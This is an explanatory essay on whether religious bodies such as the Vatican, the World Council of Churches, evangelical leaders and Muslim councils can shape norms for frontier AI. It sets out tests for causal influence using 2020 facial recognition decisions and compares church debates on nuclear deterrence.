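# Can religious institutions shape the norms governing frontier AI development?

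## Who makes the rules for frontier AI, and what religious bodies ask for

Religious institutions have issued public statements on artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2019, and several now want a say in how companies build the most powerful systems and how governments regulate them. The Catholic Church is the most prominent. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published a long teaching document on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Latin for "Magnificent Humanity"), and at its launch he compared the task to the Church's work for nuclear disarmament. Protestant, Orthodox, Muslim and Jewish leaders have also made statements, and some of their demands conflict with the pope's.

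These bodies are mostly concerned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same model can draft a letter, write software or help a military analyst sort through possible targets, so a rule about one use rarely covers the whole product. Religious bodies hope to shape the norms around such models. A norm is a shared expectation about how a company or state ought to behave, whether or not a law backs it.

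### Where the norms come from today

Companies write many of the norms themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that frontier systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that it will not knowingly supply a product that puts American soldiers and civilians at risk. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) quotes that position with approval, but also notes how weak a company's own rules can be once it has signed a military contract. It cites Anthropic's standoff with the US government, as well as reports that Google and Amazon suspended their terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government.

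Companies also sign pledges, which are public promises that no court or regulator enforces. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, launched one such pledge, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, in 2020 (Rome Call for AI Ethics, *Archbishop Pegoraro*, 2026).

National law is more binding and, in the United States, disputed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the prevailing view inside the White House in May 2026 was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and overturning most state AI laws. But more than 60 of President Trump's allies, including Steve Bannon, wrote to ask that the government test and approve the most powerful models before their release. Governments also use export controls. Since 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of the advanced chips that frontier models need.

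International talks are the slowest source of norms. The United Nations now runs a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Muslim Council of Elders (2026) describes as a platform for cooperation among all countries, including those without advanced AI of their own. Talks on autonomous weapons have a more specific aim. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that 130 states favour a binding instrument to prohibit or regulate such weapons, and that states planned to meet in Geneva in November 2026 to consider opening formal treaty negotiations.

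### The religious bodies and how they differ

Most religious bodies have no formal role in any of these decisions, but they have moral authority, meaning that others are willing to treat their judgements of right and wrong as a reason to act. How they can use this authority depends a good deal on how they are organised.

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, differs from the other religious bodies because it conducts diplomacy and signs treaties as a state does. The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026) reports that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State and the Holy See's senior diplomat, signed the pope's message to the AI for Good summit, which the United Nations' telecommunications agency held in Geneva in July 2026. The Holy See can also bring people together. That same month it hosted a gathering of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war, which ended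 with a joint declaration. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes the gathering as an explicit outgrowth of Leo's encyclical.

An encyclical is a letter from the pope to the whole Church and is among the highest forms of papal teaching. Below the pope, the bishops of a country usually act together through a bishops' conference, which may issue a pastoral letter, a teaching document with less authority than an encyclical. Conferences also share papal teaching in their own countries. For example, *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, offers readers the encyclical along with a video and infographics from Rome.

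The World Council of Churches has a broad membership but cannot instruct its member churches. Founded in 1948, it brings together 356 Protestant, Orthodox, Anglican and other churches with more than 580 million members, by its own count (World Council of Churches, 2026). The council's *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* records that its central committee, the chief governing body between assemblies, appealed in 2023 for help in lobbying governments for swift regulation and in studying the ethics of AI in theological colleges. The Catholic Church works with the council but is not a member. A Vatican official attended the committee's 2025 meeting in Johannesburg as an adviser, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Christian Unity's *Catholic Church participates in WCC Central Committee Meeting in Johannesburg* (2025).

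Evangelical Protestants are even more scattered. The Southern Baptist Convention, a large American denomination, states its positions in resolutions that delegates from its churches pass at an annual meeting. The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) explains that these do not bind any Baptist individual or entity but do indicate where Baptists agree. The convention's ethics commission published a statement of principles on AI in 2019, and in 2023 the delegates passed what The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* calls the first statement on AI by any denomination. The convention's attention seems to have shifted since then. None of the eleven texts in *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026), drafted for the June 2026 meeting, deals with AI governance. The closest affirms that online worship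 cannot replace a church that meets in person.

Some Muslim institutions have direct ties to governments. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of scholars of Islamic law, is an organ of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of states, according to the Academy's *Academy News Issue N56* (2025). Others, such as the Muslim World League, work mainly through advocacy. Arab News' *Muslim World League chief calls for ethical framework governing AI* (2026) reports a speech by the League's head, Mohammed Al-Issa, at a Moroccan university.

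Judaism and Buddhism have no office comparable to the pope's, so rabbis, rabbinical associations, Buddhist orders and national Buddhist associations speak only for themselves or their own movements. One way around this is the interfaith letter, which gathers individual signatures across traditions. In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns on AI policy, published one on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Many rabbis signed, along with a Catholic university's director of technology ethics, a Latter-day Saint scholar and an officer of a conservative Christian legal group. The signatures show agreement among people who seldom agree, but they are much weaker evidence of how many believers support them.

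### What the Catholic Church asks for

The forerunner of *Magnifica Humanitas* was *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on the differences between human and artificial intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, under Pope Francis. The note was mainly philosophical, but it also repeated Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Leo's encyclical ranks higher than the note, and he asks for more in it. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. The signing came 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, which began modern Catholic social teaching.

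Leo makes his main political demands in a few paragraphs. In paragraph 106 he calls for strong laws, independent oversight, informed users, and politicians who do not leave the job to others. He repeated the passage in an address on 21 August, adding that oversight can operate at local, national and international levels (Vatican, 2026).

In paragraph 107, Leo wants a politics able to slow things down. He also doubts that "alignment", the developers' word for training a model to behave according to chosen values, is enough when the company chooses the values. A model could follow its maker's values faithfully even if the public had no part in choosing them. Leo wants the ethical frameworks opened to discussion and held to shared standards of social justice so that, as he put it in August, no single ideology or interest dictates a system's values.

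Several AI leaders have since also called for a slowdown, according to *Experts*, a September article by Christian (2026) for the Catholic agency OSV News. The article also reported that two Catholic specialists thought the calls worth heeding.

In paragraph 108 of the encyclical, Leo treats data as a shared good, and in paragraph 111 he appeals directly to the people who develop AI. Between the two he uses the word "disarming", which he explained at the launch on 25 May. Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and admitted that he had chosen a strong word to attract attention. He said the Church had long worked for nuclear disarmament because it knew that any great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. AI now needed to be disarmed "in a similar sense", he said, by being freed from the logics that make it an instrument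 of domination, exclusion and death.

Disarming AI does not mean abolishing it. Pope Leo compared AI with nuclear energy as well as nuclear weapons, and said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone. He said the Church's nuclear campaign had been long, but did not claim that it had succeeded. He added that the Church has no technical answers and does not seek to displace those with the expertise. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was in the audience, and Leo thanked him by name for accepting the invitation.

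The encyclical is more exacting about war itself. Paragraphs 198 to 200 set three requirements for military AI, and Human Rights Watch quotes the Vatican's demand that AI in warfare face "the most rigorous ethical constraints". Leo returned to the subject on 30 October at a Vatican gathering of AI researchers. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports him saying that machines are tools, not persons, and that no one should grant them legal status or delegate life-or-death decisions to them. But he said the most urgent need was for international institutions. In his view, the principles are already known, but the world lacks a body able to put them into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and some means of redress for harm.

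### Where other religious bodies agree and differ

On 21 May 2025, a year before the encyclical, a group of mostly evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump. Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) reproduces the letter. Like Leo, the signatories want people whose main motive is not commercial to help make decisions. They propose an advisory council that would include people of faith and ethicists, and they oppose building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control."

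Unlike Pope Leo, the evangelical leaders do not want the AI revolution to slow, and they tell Trump that America must win the race. They appeal to the US government, and to a president they believe Providence put in office, rather than to the international institutions Leo looks to. The two lead signers also had access to Trump. Samuel Rodriguez spoke at his 2017 inauguration, and Johnnie Moore served on an evangelical board for his first campaign, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

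The Future of Life Institute, a secular non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has ties to both sides of this divide. It hosts the evangelicals' letter on its website and co-sponsored the Vatican gathering at which Leo spoke in October. Crediting a religious body with a change in AI policy would therefore require establishing how much the institute contributed.

The World Council of Churches is closer to the Vatican's position. Its moderator, Bishop Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, expressed gratitude for the encyclical, according to the National Council of Churches in Australia's page *How We Work*. In a June 2026 speech, summarised in the World Council's *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence* (2026), he made much the same complaint as Leo, that rules have not kept pace with the technology.

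On military AI, though, the council has gone further than the pope's October remarks. It signed the joint statement that Amnesty International published on 16 June, which has 226 signatories according to *Joint declaration signed in Geneva against use of AI in warfare* (Palombaro, 2026). The signatories want states to stop using AI, including large language models, in military targeting. They also reject the usual compromise, in which a "human in the loop" approves each strike, arguing that people who must review targets at great speed end up rubber-stamping them. Leo's October wording, a ban on delegating lethal decisions to machines, could still allow software to pick out targets for a human officer to approve, but the joint statement would not.

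Muslim bodies raise a different difficulty, about whose values the shared standards would express. In May 2025 the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy met in Doha and adopted *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), having reviewed a charter written by a Saudi state agency and ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO. The journal edition of ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) records that 53 member countries approved the charter, and presents it as a remedy for international charters that do not fully reflect Islamic values. Leo also wants shared standards, but a standard that Rome regards as universal may not seem universal in Riyadh. Because a state agency helped write the charter, it is also hard to know whether to count it as religious influence on governments or as government policy in religious terms.

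### Which demands could be met or broken

Some of these demands are specific enough for an outsider to check. In 2025, while Congress was weighing a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, the National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* announced that the association had joined other faith leaders in asking members of Congress to drop the idea. This is the clearest of the demands, since anyone can see whether Congress passes such a ban. Other demands are so broad that almost any company could say it already complies.

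| Demand | Who makes it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Let states regulate AI | National Association of Evangelicals and other faith leaders, 2025 | Whether Congress bars state AI laws |
| Convene an advisory council that includes people of faith, or give the job to an existing body | Evangelical letter to Trump, 2025 | Whether the president does so |
| Give machines no legal status | Leo XIV, October 2026 | Whether any legislature or court grants it |
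| Halt the use of AI in military targeting | World Council of Churches and co-signatories, June 2026 | Military practice, which is largely secret |
| Refuse contracts with armed forces that commit possible violations of international law | The same signatories | Contracts, where public; the parties will dispute what counts as a violation |
| Independent oversight | *Magnifica Humanitas*, 106 | Partly checkable: whether an outside body exists and can compel a company to act |
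| A politics able to slow things down | *Magnifica Humanitas*, 107 | Partly checkable: whether a government has the legal power to delay a model |
| Build no smarter-than-human machine that nobody can control | Evangelical letter to Trump, 2025 | Nothing, until someone defines control |
| Treat data as a shared good | *Magnifica Humanitas*, 108 | Nothing, without a rule on who may use which data |
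| "Disarm" AI | *Magnifica Humanitas*, 110 | Nothing as it stands |

Broad demands suit an encyclical, which has to serve Catholics in every country, probably for decades. A pope who named a particular bill or test for models would soon look out of date. But broad demands also make it easy to claim credit. If a government set up an independent AI regulator next year, admirers of the encyclical could point to paragraph 106. Bannon and his co-signatories could also claim credit, because they wrote a letter asking for government vetting of models in the same month that Leo published the encyclical.

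## How to judge whether a religious body changed what a company or state did

The first step in judging rival claims of credit is to state exactly who acted on whom, and to change what. "The Vatican has influenced AI" is too vague to check. "The Pontifical Academy for Life led IBM to drop a product in June 2020 by getting it to sign a pledge that February" is better because evidence could show it to be false. The next step is to find out how large the change was and whether the religious body caused it.

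### The levels of change

Companies and states respond to moral pressure in ways that differ a great deal in value. From least to most demanding, the levels of change are:

1. Changed words. An executive or minister starts to talk differently, for example by describing AI as a matter of human dignity.
2. Changed agenda. People with power take up a question they had ignored. A legislature holds a hearing, or a board orders a study.
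3. Changed formal policy. A company rewrites its terms of sale, a parliament passes a law, or a state signs a treaty.
4. Changed conduct at a cost. The company or state acts differently and gives up something it wanted, such as revenue, a weapon or a lead over a rival.

A company can reach the third level and stop there, with a policy that its staff ignore. It can also slip back once public attention fades, so any placement on the scale needs a date.

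A change in what a company or state says is the lowest-ranked evidence, but it still counts. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point out that researchers can observe norms only indirectly, but that people who break a norm tend to justify themselves, which gives researchers something to study. Their example is the United States, which felt obliged to justify keeping land mines in South Korea. American officials evidently recognised an emerging norm against mines even as they broke it. Similarly, if an AI company starts justifying a military contract, that suggests a norm exists, though not that the company obeys it.

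### Five tests of cause

The hard part is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the religious body's action. Nobody can observe it, but five tests help to estimate it:

1. Timing: did the change come after the pressure?
2. Match: is it the change that the religious body specifically asked for?
3. Cost: did the company or state give anything up?
4. Comparison: did others under no such pressure do the same?
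5. Record: do minutes, memoirs, edited drafts or similar documents link the pressure to the decision?

Timing is the easiest evidence to check and the weakest, since many things happen before any decision. If the religious body acted only after the decision, the claim that it influenced the decision can usually be rejected, unless the company anticipated the pressure and acted early.

A match between what a religious body demanded and what a company or state did is stronger evidence of influence when the demand was unusual. If bishops propose a clause that nobody else wanted and it appears in the final text, that is probably not a coincidence.

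How much a company or state gives up to make a change is better evidence of whether the change is real than of who caused it. A company that gives up nothing may have planned the change anyway, or may only want the publicity.

Comparing companies or states that a religious body tried to influence with similar ones it did not comes closest to showing what would have happened without it. A written record of the decision is the most direct evidence, but companies seldom publish their minutes, and memoir writers have reasons to flatter themselves and their hosts.

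Researchers should apply the same tests to rival explanations. Finnemore and Sikkink contrast how two scholars of morality in politics, E. H. Carr and David Lumsdaine, supported their arguments. Carr illustrated his views with anecdotes, which left him open to the charge of wishful thinking. Lumsdaine, who argued that moral concern helps to explain foreign aid, worked out what would follow from the alternative explanations and collected evidence to decide between them.

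### How norms spread, and why early influence may not show

Even a successful campaign can go decades without changing a law. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle for norms. In the first stage, advocates try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new norm. They need an organisation to work from, often one that has other purposes too, as a church does. If enough states agree, the norm passes a tipping point and enters a "cascade", in which states copy one another because they want legitimacy, acceptance and esteem. In the last stage, people follow the norm out of habit and stop arguing about it, just as few people today debate whether women should vote.

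Women's suffrage shows how slow the first stage can be. The Seneca Falls Convention, an early American meeting on women's rights, was held in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries acted even when they faced no such pressure at home.

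The campaign against land mines moved much faster. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by December. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of states adopt it, and that some states matter more than others. France and Britain made land mines, so their support counted for more than support from a country that had no mines to give up.

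The one-third figure probably does not carry over to frontier AI, where a third of the leading companies might be two firms. It seems more useful to identify critical actors, those without whom the goal fails.

This life cycle complicates the five tests. Anyone who judged the suffrage movement in 1880 by the laws it had won would have called it a failure. Religious campaigns on AI are only a few years old, and nobody can yet tell whether they are in the same position or are more like the temperance campaign against alcohol, which shared many organisers with the suffrage movement but never reached a tipping point.

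The comparison test can also mislead late in the cycle. After 1930, governments that faced no suffrage movement gave women the vote, copying a norm that earlier campaigns had built. Comparing them with governments that did face a movement would wrongly suggest that the movements had no effect. So when a company under no pressure makes the same change as one under pressure, it matters which of them moved first.

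### Influence too diffuse to test

Some defenders of the churches would say that all this misses how religious teaching works. An engineer might absorb it from a school, a sermon or a parent, then act on it thirty years later without making the connection. Finnemore and Sikkink lend this some support by arguing that the norms people have fully absorbed are the most powerful and the hardest to see, because nobody discusses whether to follow them.

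As the objection says, missing evidence does not disprove influence, so the fair verdict in such cases is "not shown" rather than "none". But the same argument would let anyone, including novelists, philosophy lecturers and the Future of Life Institute, claim credit for anything. Whoever claims influence still has to point to observable evidence, though it can be weaker than meeting minutes or a memoir.

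Unusual vocabulary would be evidence of influence. The founders of the Rome Call use the coined word "algorethics", and if a ministry with no ties to the Vatican put that word in its rules, researchers could trace where it came from. It would also be evidence if a company began to justify a practice it used to treat as routine, as in the case of the Korean land mines. So would a difference between similar people, for example if legislators who had attended Vatican meetings on AI later voted differently from party colleagues who had not. That comparison would need care, because legislators who accept such invitations may already agree with the hosts.

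Evidence of this kind can support a claim that a church changed the language or agenda of a company or state, but it will rarely be enough to show that the church changed a policy or made a company give something up.

### A worked example: facial recognition in 2020

Three decisions about facial recognition in June 2020 make a good test case because their timing makes Vatican influence look likely. The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry signed the Rome Call on 28 February 2020, according to *The call*, a page on the pledge's website. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software.

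Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its own Rekognition system, with exceptions for groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to American police departments until the country had a law "grounded in human rights" (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020).

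The claim to test is that signing the Rome Call led IBM and Microsoft to make these decisions. One difficulty is that Amazon had not signed but still paused police use of its facial recognition technology. Another is that George Floyd's murder by a police officer on 25 May had set off weeks of intense protest. ITPro's *Amazon halts police use of its facial recognition tech* gives these protests as the background to Amazon's pause.

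IBM had begun to withdraw before it signed in February, so the June date is weaker evidence for the claim than it first appears. Rivero (2020), in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*, traces the withdrawal to Gender Shades, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They found that commercial systems were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and that IBM's had the widest gap, at 34.4 percentage points.

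IBM responded in January 2019 with a more varied set of a million photographs of faces. That March an NBC reporter revealed that the company had taken them from Flickr without asking the photographers or their subjects. In September 2019, five months before the Rome Call, IBM quietly removed its "Detect Faces" tool from the services it sold to developers.

Microsoft also started early. Its statement, quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*, refers to two years of work on principles, which would mean the work began in mid-2018. *That Time Microsoft President Brad Smith Met the Pope* (Dobush, 2019) reports that Smith met Pope Francis in February 2019, before the signing, but even that meeting came too late to explain the origin of Microsoft's policy.

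Fox Business' *Vatican joins IBM, Microsoft to call for facial recognition regulation* reports that at the signing, the three together called for regulation of intrusive technologies such as facial recognition. Because the appeal was for regulation rather than for companies to stop selling a product, Microsoft's decision to wait for a law fits it fairly well, and IBM's exit fits it less well. However, the Los Angeles Times notes that Smith had already been urging lawmakers to act for two years, so Microsoft may have influenced the joint appeal at least as much as the Vatican influenced Microsoft.

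The signatories seem to have given up very little. Smith said Microsoft had no American police departments as customers for the software. IBM's facial recognition business brought in no significant revenue, according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2020), and Consumer Reports described it as trailing its competitors. Amazon, which had not signed, did supply state and local police, so it probably gave up the most.

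IBM's change was also narrower than it first sounded. Privacy International complained at the time, in *IBM (not) ending facial recognition*, that the company's wording was ambiguous. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports that in 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics system whose later stages include matching faces for the police. The system compares a photograph with a whole database, which IBM had described in September 2020 as the method most open to abuse. IBM denied any conflict with its promise, saying that the system could not process video and was not a tool of mass surveillance. The contract runs until June 2028, according to the Home Office (2023).

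Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. But according to Computer Weekly, a US government inventory disclosed in January 2024 that the FBI was using Rekognition. All three companies changed their formal policy, and only Amazon has much of a case for the fourth level.

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from a comparison with Amazon, which had made no promise to the Vatican yet acted in the same week as the two companies that had. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* called the move a reversal of the company's long-standing defence of police use. Amazon had faced some religious pressure, since Catholic nuns had put a resolution about the software to its shareholders, but this was a separate campaign. Amazon may also have been copying IBM. If so, the Vatican could claim some indirect credit, but only with evidence that it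 had influenced IBM.

The public record contains no such evidence. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* (Bernoff) reproduces the letter to Congress from IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna. Krishna named George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor, recalled a 1953 IBM letter on equal opportunity and cited the company's own principles. He did not mention the Vatican or the Rome Call. A later letter from IBM's head of government affairs, Padilla, urged Congress to pass a police reform bill named after Floyd. IBM did not explain its timing, according to Reuters' *IBM exits facial recognition business, calls for police reform* (2020). Amazon said only that it hoped to give Congress time to write rules.

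Nobody has shown that the Rome Call caused any of the three decisions, and it was probably not a major cause. The protests explain the timing better, and the research on bias explains why facial recognition was already an embarrassment. An internal memo from IBM or Microsoft that cited the pledge would be a reason to reconsider. The Vatican can fairly claim to have helped change what companies said, because it brought two large companies together to call for regulation in public, although one of them was already doing so. That regulation has been slow to come. Kimery (2026) reports in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that in September 2026 members of Congress were still reviving a proposal to restrict federal agencies' use of biometric surveillance.

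### Common errors

To judge whether a pledge changed conduct, one would have to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. In June 2020 that comparison did not favour the signatories of the Rome Call. In January 2023 Pope Francis called the growing number of signatories "a significant step" (L'Osservatore Romano, 2023). That number shows how many organisations are willing to associate themselves with the Vatican, but it is easily mistaken for evidence of conduct.

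Praise is just as easy to mistake for policy. At the signing, IBM's executive vice president, John Kelly, thanked the Vatican for its leadership and said that IBM put ethics before profits. But *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) noted that neither IBM nor Microsoft had said whether it would police what customers did with AI on its cloud services. Kelly's speech belongs on the first level of change.

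Another error is to credit the best-known member of a coalition. Global Voices' *Black Lives Matter forces an IBM U-turn on facial recognition* (2020) credited the protesters, who have a better claim than the Vatican. When Amazon extended its pause in 2021, a Common Dreams headline (2021) credited organising, although Amazon had given no reason.

Buolamwini and Gebru were far less famous than the pope or Black Lives Matter, but part of their influence is much easier to demonstrate. A follow-up study in January 2019 found that the companies they had examined had all changed their tools to reduce bias, the fault they had identified. Rivero notes that IBM cited their paper when it released its new photographs. The case for their influence therefore passes the tests of timing, match and record, while the case for the Rome Call's influence on the decisions of 2020 does not pass all three.

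## Taking a moral position: how churches judged nuclear deterrence

Before a religious body can press a government or a company over a dangerous technology, it must first decide whether to tolerate the technology on conditions or condemn it. Pope Leo has set three conditions for military AI, while the World Council of Churches and its co-signatories want armed forces to stop using AI for targeting altogether. Churches faced the same choice over nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. They have argued about it since 1945, and several have changed their minds.

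### The argument against deterrence

Most Christian thinking about war draws on the just war tradition, a set of principles about when a state may fight and how. The principle of discrimination forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. The principle of proportionality forbids harm that outweighs the good a war could do. Critics of deterrence built a short argument on this basis:

1. It is wrong to kill civilians indiscriminately.
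2. It is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do, even if one intends it only in response to an attack.
3. Deterrence requires a government to intend to kill civilians indiscriminately if an enemy attacks.
4. Therefore deterrence is wrong.

Few churches dispute that the indiscriminate destruction of cities is wrong. The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of the world's Catholic bishops in the 1960s, called it a crime against God and humanity. *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a pastoral letter on nuclear weapons from the US National Conference of Catholic Bishops, applied this judgment even to a country retaliating after its own cities had been destroyed. Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans, a former paratroop chaplain in the Second World War, objected that on such reasoning the Allies would never have attacked German cities and the Nazis would have won (quoted in Christianity Today's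 *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*). His objection will not persuade anyone who thinks the bombing of German cities was also wrong.

A government can deny the third premise by saying it aims only at military targets. William Clark, President Reagan's national security adviser, told the bishops in January 1983 that the United States "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such". The bishops accepted this as an answer on discrimination but not on proportionality. Their advisers told them the American war plan listed 60 military targets in Moscow and 40,000 across the Soviet Union. Officials conceded that a large exchange of strikes on military targets would kill almost as many people as strikes on cities.

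Another way to deny the premise is to keep the weapons without ever intending to fire them. Bullert (1989), in *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused the American bishops of relying on this bluff. He asked whether the deceit was itself immoral, and whether an enemy would fear a country that had declared nuclear retaliation wrong and had not trained its troops for it. However, the bishops did not rule out every retaliatory strike on a military target, though they forbade attacks on cities and expressed "profound skepticism" about any other use.

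The second premise troubled the Catholic bishops of England and Wales, who discussed it in private that same January. *Meeting with Roman Catholic Bishops of England and Wales* (Goodall, 1983) is a Cabinet Office official's account of the discussion. Bishop Butler said his objections would no longer apply if deterrence were certain to work, because nobody would then have to carry out the threat. Bishop Holland replied that moral judgements need only certainty based on what generally happens. Since no government was likely to attack a nuclear power, he said, the occasion to retaliate would not arise and the intention to do so was irrelevant.

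Goodall thought this exchange impressed the other bishops, but Holland had answered a question about intention with a claim about probability. A burglar who has resolved to shoot anyone who wakes up has a murderous intention even if no one does. A claim about what generally happens also offers little reassurance when one exception could kill millions.

### The case for tolerating it

Defenders of deterrence answer its critics mainly by arguing that it prevents war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a country that gave up its weapons might invite attack or blackmail. The American bishops observed that the absence of nuclear war does not prove that deterrence prevented it. Pope John Paul II thought in 1980 that deterrence had probably prevented a major war, but he asked whether it always would.

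The reply, if correct, shows that giving up deterrence might also be morally objectionable, especially for small countries that a stronger neighbour could threaten, but it does not show that any of the three premises is false. Many churches therefore settled on conditional acceptance, the position that a state may rely on deterrence only as a step towards disarmament. John Paul II gave the best-known version in a message to the United Nations in June 1982. He said that in the conditions of the time deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", though not as an end in itself.

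Bullert pointed out that the American bishops never said how fast a state had to disarm. A government could therefore always claim to be making progress, and its critics had no agreed way to show that it had broken the bishops' terms. Religious bodies that accept military AI on conditions will have the same problem unless they say what would violate those conditions.

The Church of England's *The Ethics of Nuclear Weapons* (2018) lists a difficulty for each position on deterrence. Those who condemn possession must explain why only the unscrupulous should have nuclear weapons. Those who accept possession but forbid use must justify building weapons that may never be used. Those who would permit some use must show how it could be proportionate and spare civilians.

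### Early judgements, 1945 to 1965

The Federal Council of Churches, which brought together many of the large American Protestant denominations, made two quite different judgments of nuclear weapons within five years. The first came in 1945, when the Methodist bishop G. Bromley Oxnam and the lawyer John Foster Dulles, speaking for the Council, opposed the use of the bomb and warned that if "a professedly Christian nation" felt free to use atomic energy in this way, other countries would accept that verdict (Time's *Doubts & Fears*). Nine years later Dulles, by then Secretary of State, announced the policy of massive retaliation.

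In 1946 a commission of theologians went further in the council's report *Atomic Warfare and the Christian Faith*, calling the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki "morally indefensible", according to The American Spectator's *Religiously Remembering Hiroshima*. One member, Reinhold Niebuhr, was the leading advocate of Christian realism, which holds that force may be necessary to restrain evil in a sinful world. He thought the war had been just and that Americans should still repent of how they had fought it. His *Editorial Note* (Niebuhr, 1946) described one of the commission's proposals, that American Christians pay for relief work in the two cities as a token of guilt.

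The council's second report, *The Christian Conscience and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, appeared in December 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb and American troops were fighting in Korea. In the report, a commission of sixteen clergy and laymen concluded that if an enemy used atomic weapons against the United States or its friends, retaliation in kind "could be justifiable", as Time's *How About the Bomb* reported. The first report had condemned an attack without warning and the second discussed a reply to one, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. Still, the council seems unlikely to have reached the second conclusion if the United States had remained the only country with the bomb.

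Other Christian bodies were just as divided. Time reported that the Vatican's newspaper endorsed President Truman's 1950 decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and indicated that no other course was practicable. In a statement reprinted in Life and Work, a Church of Scotland magazine, the World Council of Churches' executive committee called the bomb the latest step in a perversion of warfare that was "a sin against God".

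Popes then became more critical. In his 1963 encyclical *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"), John XXIII called for a ban on nuclear weapons and for countries to reduce their stockpiles "equally and simultaneously". However, this wording gave each side a reason to wait for the other. The Second Vatican Council condemned the arms race in 1965 but did not reach a verdict on deterrence.

### The Church of England rejects its own report

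In October 1982, a working party chaired by John Austin Baker, an Anglican bishop, asked the Church of England to condemn Britain's nuclear weapons. Its report, *The Church and the Bomb* (1982), concluded that just war principles forbid the use of nuclear weapons. It recommended that Britain give up its own deterrent without waiting for other countries to disarm, and later end its other forms of reliance on nuclear weapons, including American air and submarine bases.

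The government rejected the advice at once. Peter Blaker, a defence minister, told Parliament on 26 October that he welcomed the Church's part in the debate, but that unilateral disarmament would undermine deterrence and give the Soviet Union less reason to negotiate (Hansard, 1982).

The General Synod, the Church's governing body, debated the report on 10 February 1983. Robert Runcie, the Archbishop of Canterbury, called its recommendations neither coherent nor convincing, according to the catalogue entry for *Robert Runcie Synod speech on nuclear weapons* (1983). He also warned that a move in the Church towards unilateral disarmament would undermine peace talks and have a "traumatic effect" on NATO, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Church of England rejects unilateral A-disarmament* (1983). The Synod rejected unilateral disarmament by a large majority. It said the Church's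 task was to ask moral questions, not to set defence strategy, and that governments had a duty to maintain adequate forces to deter aggression.

But the Synod also accepted an amendment on the first use of nuclear weapons, an idea the Bishop of Birmingham had explained to The Spectator (1983). The amended motion stated that even a small-scale first use could never be morally justified. This directly challenged NATO, which relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first because the Soviet side had far larger conventional forces. The Synod did not say how NATO should compensate for its smaller conventional forces.

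The challenge attracted little notice. Time headlined its article *General Synod gives cautious approval to nuclear deterrence*. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, was said to have been angered by the working party's report, but the Church Times reported that she called the debate "marvellous". She could welcome the Synod's acceptance of deterrence while ignoring the condition attached to it.

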